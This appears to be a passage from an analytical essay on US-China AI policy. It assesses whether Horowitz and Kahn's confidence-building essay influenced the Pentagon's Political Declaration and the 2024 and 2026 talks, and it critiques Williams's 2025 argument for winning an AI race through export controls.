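Showing that the essay changed policy would require evidence such as an internal memo that cites it or a negotiator who recalls using it. An idea that appeared first in the essay and later in a government text would be weaker evidence, but still useful. A general resemblance between the essay and later policy proves very little, because other people had made similar proposals. Imbrie and Kania, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had suggested measures to limit misperception between the great powers over AI. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for American and Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and he too cited the 1972 agreement.

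The clearest documented use of Horowitz and Kahn's essay is in the workshop paper by Shoker and colleagues. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants designed CBMs for *foundation models*, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper opens by listing dangers, including accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict, and its first note cites the essay alongside definitions of those terms. Note 21 cites the essay again, on starting small.

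The participants extended the idea beyond drone boats. Besides crisis hotlines, they proposed watermarks for AI-generated content, shared reports of incidents and published descriptions of a model's capabilities and risks. AI companies could carry out many of these measures themselves. According to the paper, companies can also share safety research while keeping private what improves performance, which partly answers the worry about helping a rival. The two notes cite the essay for definitions and an argument, not for any of the measures. The citations are good evidence that people in the field read the essay, but the workshop did not make government policy.

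### The authors in the Pentagon

Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022, according to the transcript in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He was the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and became a deputy assistant secretary of defense in July 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. Before leaving in August 2024, he played a major role in revising Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

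Kahn worked in the same office on assignment from CSET. CSET's *Lauren Kahn* calls her a policy analyst, while LLRX calls her a policy advisor. Neither gives dates. She was still at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2022. According to LLRX, her job included developing national and international norms for AI and autonomy.

These posts gave both authors a chance to act on their ideas, but the essay may have had little to do with their appointments. Horowitz had already worked on force planning at the Pentagon, according to his official biography, the U.S. Department of War's *Michael C. Horowitz*. When the interviewer at CSIS asked Horowitz how his scholarship related to his job, the interviewer mentioned his 2010 book on how armed forces adopt new technology. The Pentagon also influenced the scholarship, as the Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon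 programme for social science, helped pay for Horowitz and Kahn's companion article.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

On 16 February 2023, ten months after Horowitz arrived, the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Under the November 2023 text, armed forces should test AI systems throughout their life cycles, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, train users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

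Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. Fifty-four had done so by the first meeting of endorsing states the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia had not joined by January 2024, when Horowitz said in the CSIS interview that he hoped every country would.

The declaration resembles the code of conduct among like-minded states that Horowitz and Scharre had discussed in 2021. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through its text paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the declaration. They trace the clause on bias to the Pentagon's own AI principles, which predate the essay, and offer the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the senior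 oversight the declaration calls for. They do not mention the essay. Horowitz may well have influenced the declaration from his office, but the evidence that the essay did is weak.

The declaration is also limited as a CBM. Endorsing states promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out, but they don't have to warn a rival about a deployment or follow rules when their drones meet. Two weeks after the launch, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) called on both countries to move from unilateral statements to shared measures. Without China's participation, a declaration built largely on American practice could do little to prevent the two countries from misreading each other's actions near Taiwan.

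### Human control of nuclear weapons, and the talks of 2026

The declaration's November text has no clause on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi addressed them separately in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use them. Horowitz and Scharre had discussed a very similar idea in 2021, and Kahn's *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (2022) recommended that the five major nuclear powers jointly declare much the same thing. Kahn argued that they would give up nothing by doing so, because they already kept humans in control.

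Again, there are other possible sources. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre had publicly rejected automated nuclear retaliation in 2019, and in 2022 the United States made human involvement official policy and joined Britain and France in a public commitment to it. In January 2024, Horowitz invited every nuclear-armed state to make the same commitment. His invitation is the most direct link between one of the authors and the agreement, but he was speaking as an official about existing policy, and he had left the Pentagon before Biden and Xi met.

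The agreement between Biden and Xi also leaves out Kahn's requests for human involvement in early warning and for no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. It therefore doesn't address Lin's worry about a president who has only a machine's assessment to go on.

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, but their officials had already met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments would create a channel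 for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen, just after Washington had tightened its export controls on advanced chips, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The incident channel resembles the consultation arrangements of 1972 more closely than the Political Declaration does, but this does not show that the essay influenced it. Hotlines are much older than the essay, and by 2026 the two leaders were discussing superintelligence, a very different subject from drone boats and misread manoeuvres. Horowitz was still recommending an autonomous incidents agreement that year, which suggests that governments had not taken up his most distinctive proposal.

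Whether the channel works will depend on which incidents the two governments count as AI-related and on whether each answers when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

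## From 2025: the case for winning an AI race with China

Brandon Kirk Williams's *Winning the Defining Contest* appeared online in The Washington Quarterly on 7 July 2025, in volume 48, number 2. It does not discuss nuclear war. The essays of 2020 and 2021 were mainly about preventing a war, while Williams wants the United States to stay ahead of China. He calls their struggle over AI and innovation "the defining geopolitical contest of the twenty-first century".

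When he wrote the essay, Williams was a senior fellow at the Center for Global Security Research, part of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the American government. He notes that his opinions are his own. He mentions deterrence mostly as something AI could strengthen, partly by giving armed forces an advantage in decision-making. He doesn't address Johnson's fear that faster decisions would push a weaker state towards automatic retaliation.

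Williams starts in October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed its first wave of *export controls* (rules that require a licence to sell listed technology to certain foreign buyers) on advanced chips. The next month, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek unveiled a language model that competed with the best American ones and that anyone could download and modify. Shares in Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell sharply. Williams thinks the episode destroyed the assumption that American leadership in AI was safe.

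### From Xi's speeches to city hall

Williams describes a system in which Xi sets the direction and cities do much of the work. Xi's slogan, "new productive forces", refers to new technologies, above all AI, that are supposed to keep the Chinese economy growing. In a June 2024 speech, Xi admitted that China was weak in original innovation, had too few top scientists and depended on foreign-controlled technologies. The Communist Party responded that year by directing venture capital, state funds and *patient capital* (money whose owners can wait many years for a return) into new industries.

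Local officials have strong reasons to follow. Williams cites the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei, who compares the Chinese technology economy to a bird cage. The state looks after the cage and feeds the new birds, while older, low-tech industries lose their place. Officials who attach themselves to a successful industry can rise in the party, as Xi did in Zhejiang province during the internet boom of the 2000s, and cities therefore compete. According to Williams, local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022.

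His main example is Hefei, an inland city that began moving public money into high-tech manufacturing in 2008. It now runs twelve government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds that invest in young companies. The city also offers these companies generous terms on property. The University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, supplies skilled graduates. The city has become a centre for electric vehicles, sustainable energy and quantum computing.

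Hefei shows that the method can work, but it was picked as an example after it had succeeded, and its best-known industries are not AI. Williams also reports that billions of dollars were lost on failed Chinese chip projects, including a plant in Wuhan that never produced a chip. Williams does not say how many cities tried to copy Hefei or what they got for their money, which a reader would need to know to judge the model.

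DeepSeek fits Williams's account poorly. Its chief executive's hedge fund financed it, without state funding or outside investors. Williams mentions this as a sign that China may be short of capital. It is also a reason to doubt how much central direction matters, since the company that most alarmed Washington did not come out of the system he describes.

The Chinese armed forces expect to benefit too. They speak of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would connect sensors, weapons and commanders and help one side's whole system defeat the other's. Williams reports that Norinco, a Chinese arms company, has demonstrated AI for command and control, intelligence collection, drone swarms and disrupting an enemy's thinking. A company's demonstrations are weak evidence of what an army can do in war. He also cites a 2023 RAND study that found Chinese military writers both excited about AI and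 insecure about their position relative to the United States. He still tells American officials not to count on Chinese caution. That is prudent advice for a planner, but it means the RAND evidence doesn't affect his conclusion.

### Capital and chips

Williams thinks China's money is limited. Falling property and tax revenues threaten the cities that pay for innovation, and start-ups training large models need a lot of capital for a long time. In March 2025 the government announced a $138 billion guidance fund to supply some of it. The fund combines public and private money and covers technology in general, so the figure is a poor guide to what the state will spend on AI.

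The shortage of chips is harder to fix with money. Progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. Algorithms and data can cross a border over the internet, but compute comes mostly from physical chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and frontier developers need tens of thousands of the newest ones. The American government can therefore block sales of the chips and the machines that make them, especially tools that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

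China has responded by trying to build its own chip industry. Williams puts the third round of its national chip fund at $47.5 billion. He also writes that Chinese manufacturers spent more than $26 billion in 2024 on older lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. But he cites a Bloomberg article from 22 August 2024, which is too early to cover the full year, and its headline refers to "chip gear", a broader category. Chinese companies probably spent more on equipment in 2024 than he suggests, but the article does not show how much went on lithography.

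These purchases mostly help China make *legacy chips*, the older kinds found in cars and appliances. Williams cites a projection that China will make about a third of the world's supply. A country could dominate that market and still lack the chips it needs to train advanced AI.

### What Williams wants Washington to do

He advises the United States to "run faster" while making it harder for China to catch up. He wants the government to adopt AI quickly in its own offices, and he opposes regulation based on exaggerated risks. He would encourage investment in data centres, open-source AI and chip factories at home.

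To slow China, he would update export controls as AI changes, stop Chinese companies from discreetly having chips made in Taiwan, and cut off the tools and skilled workers that keep Chinese chip plants running. He also wants to restrict American investment in Chinese companies. By his figures, American investors put more than $40 billion into Chinese AI ventures between 2015 and 2021. He concedes that screening so many deals would take a lot of work.

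Williams considers allies an advantage that China cannot match. He thinks Washington should work with them on standards, military uses of AI and open-source models, so that other countries prefer American technology. To secure talent, he wants continued immigration and more spending on education. The United States relies heavily on researchers from China, but a government that treats technology as a contest with China may find it hard to keep attracting them. Williams doesn't explain how it could do both.

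The White House published a plan with a similar title, "Winning the AI Race", in the same month as the essay. Williams drew on an executive order of January 2025 and an April memorandum on AI in government, so the administration more likely influenced the essay than the reverse. The administration had already set its own policy on chips. According to NIPP, an American defence think tank, the Commerce Department had rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of limits on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

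### A slow spread or a sprint?

Williams describes AI as a *general-purpose technology*, which, like electricity, has its effects through gradual adoption across the whole economy. He takes this idea from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose book examines how the spread of technology shapes economic competition between great powers. Williams expects the contest to last decades and thinks the country that spreads AI most successfully will gain a decisive edge.

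But he also describes a race between American and Chinese laboratories to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He urges the Trump administration to prepare before AGI appears. Although the essay's subtitle calls the spread of AI a race, he writes at one point that it is "far from another race between great powers".

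The two descriptions can both be true, since AGI would need time to spread, but they lead to different priorities. Suppose export controls delay Chinese AI by two years. If AGI is near and gives its first owner a large advantage, perhaps because it can help design its successor, those two years could be worth almost any sacrifice. If AI instead takes forty years to change the economy, China could make up the delay by training workers better or getting factories to adopt AI sooner, and Washington would do better to focus on its own schools and firms.

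Williams recommends policies for both cases, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is right. But he doesn't say how likely he thinks each case is, and so doesn't say which policies to give up when they conflict. The clearest conflict is over safety. In a sprint, pausing to test a system could mean losing the lead, whereas in a race lasting several decades, a few months of testing would do little harm and might persuade more people to use the technology.

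Other researchers have begun to look more closely at AGI and great-power rivalry. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on US-China competition has received less rigorous attention than the technology itself. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with Horowitz's former institute, Perry World House, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. Williams mentions the prospect of AGI several times but discusses neither danger.

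### Do chip controls work?

Williams's main evidence that the export controls work is a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang was in a good position to know that the controls hurt DeepSeek. But the company later released a model that competed with the best American ones, so his remark doesn't settle whether the controls protected the American lead.

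Williams also predicts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will achieve "technological parity" with American chips "soon enough", but he warns policymakers not to believe exaggerated claims about Huawei's ability to match the best chips in quality and quantity. He probably expects Huawei to design a comparable chip before it can manufacture enough of them. He says it is unproven whether Chinese plants can meet near-term demand. If Huawei made chips as good as Nvidia's but only a tenth as many, China would still have far less compute.

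A harder problem concerns his view that controls usefully force China to spend heavily on its own industry. The spending is a burden now, but if it succeeds, American companies will face a permanent competitor and Washington will lose its leverage. Controls make most sense if the decisive years come before Huawei catches up, but he leaves that timetable open.

Some of this can be checked against events since July 2025. Williams wrote that American policy had "coalesced" around export controls and related measures. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. By 9 December Horowitz and two colleagues had written about the consequences in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations. One argument for such sales is that the money Chinese laboratories spend on Nvidia chips does not help Huawei improve its own. Beijing seems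 to have seen this too. In November, as the hawkish Washington think tank FDD noted, China had banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding.

The H200 decision makes Williams's view of the controls harder to test. Washington relaxed them within months of his essay, so nobody can say how far behind China would be under the strict policy he wanted. By his own account, Chinese companies were already getting chips legally or through smuggling before the decision.

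Williams also predicted that China would use its ability to bring governments together to make up for weaknesses in its AI. This took little foresight, because China had already announced a governance initiative, which he cites. On 26 July 2025, nineteen days after his essay appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, as NIPP recounts.

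### The case against a race

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, rejected the premise of the White House plan. He argued that the administration treats AI like the space race or the nuclear build-up, as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He considered this misleading because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership.

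Much of what Williams reports supports Kahl. Most American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies offer cheap ones that anyone can modify. American firms have better chips, but Chinese factories are adopting autonomous production faster. A country could therefore lead in the most capable models but trail in robots, or have the best laboratories but lose most of the world's users. Williams never says what would count as winning. A Carnegie Endowment podcast discusses what it would mean to beat China in AI and whether policymakers overstate the threat. Without a definition of winning, officials cannot tell whether a costly policy has worked or when they could safely relax it.

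The belief in a finish line may itself also be dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, poses serious risks to American security. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Such resilience closely parallels second-strike capability, because a government confident that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to cut corners on safety or to attack the rival's data centres before the breakthrough came.

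The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes a related objection, that pursuing AGI and denying China chips reflect a misdiagnosis inherited from the Cold War. Williams partly anticipates this. He notes that decades of trade have tied the American and Chinese economies together, as the American and Soviet economies never were, and says this calls for a different approach. But most of his measures for slowing China involve cutting those ties.

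Technology companies have also had something to gain from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already warned of a Chinese victory in an essay against safety regulation. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence when someone cites China as grounds for regulating less. They don't make the argument false, though, and Williams worked for a government laboratory rather than a technology company.

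Kahl's argument also has a limit. A contest without a single finish line can still have stages that matter a great deal. A navy that was two years ahead in AI during a war over Taiwan would benefit from that lead even if the competition had no final winner. Keeping the best chips from the Chinese armed forces can be sensible for that reason alone. And if AGI allowed one country to speed up its own research until nobody could catch it, there would be something like a finish line. Kahl's argument seems stronger on present evidence, because the two countries lead in different things, but that evidence comes from a world without AGI.

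### The journal's other technology essays

None of the nine essays in the next issue, for autumn 2025, was about AI, according to the contents listed in *Current Journal Contents* (2025), a monthly publication from MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. Several dealt with technology or economic pressure.

Bohman, Wong and Ferguson's study of more than 200 Chinese sanctions cases from 2010 to 2025 is the closest to Williams's subject. They found that Beijing was using old methods alongside the wave of new economic weapons that other analysts had described. Lami Kim argued that the United States was falling behind Russia and China in the market for small modular reactors, a compact type of nuclear power plant, where the first sellers gain a significant advantage. The claim resembles Williams's, though a reactor market is easier to judge because one can count the sales.

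Thomas Colley and Huw Dylan examined open-source intelligence, in which investigators use publicly available material to expose war crimes, corruption and military aggression. Its success over the past decade has provoked a counter-offensive, which they divided into seven parts. Mitchell Gallagher considered whether the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, should admit new members. New members could bring useful capabilities but might weaken the trust that existing members have built since 1946, so he suggested admitting them selectively and in phases.

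Winter and spring issues followed in 2026 and appear in MP-IDSA's June and April listings. In the spring issue, *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) returned to the difficulty of judging China.
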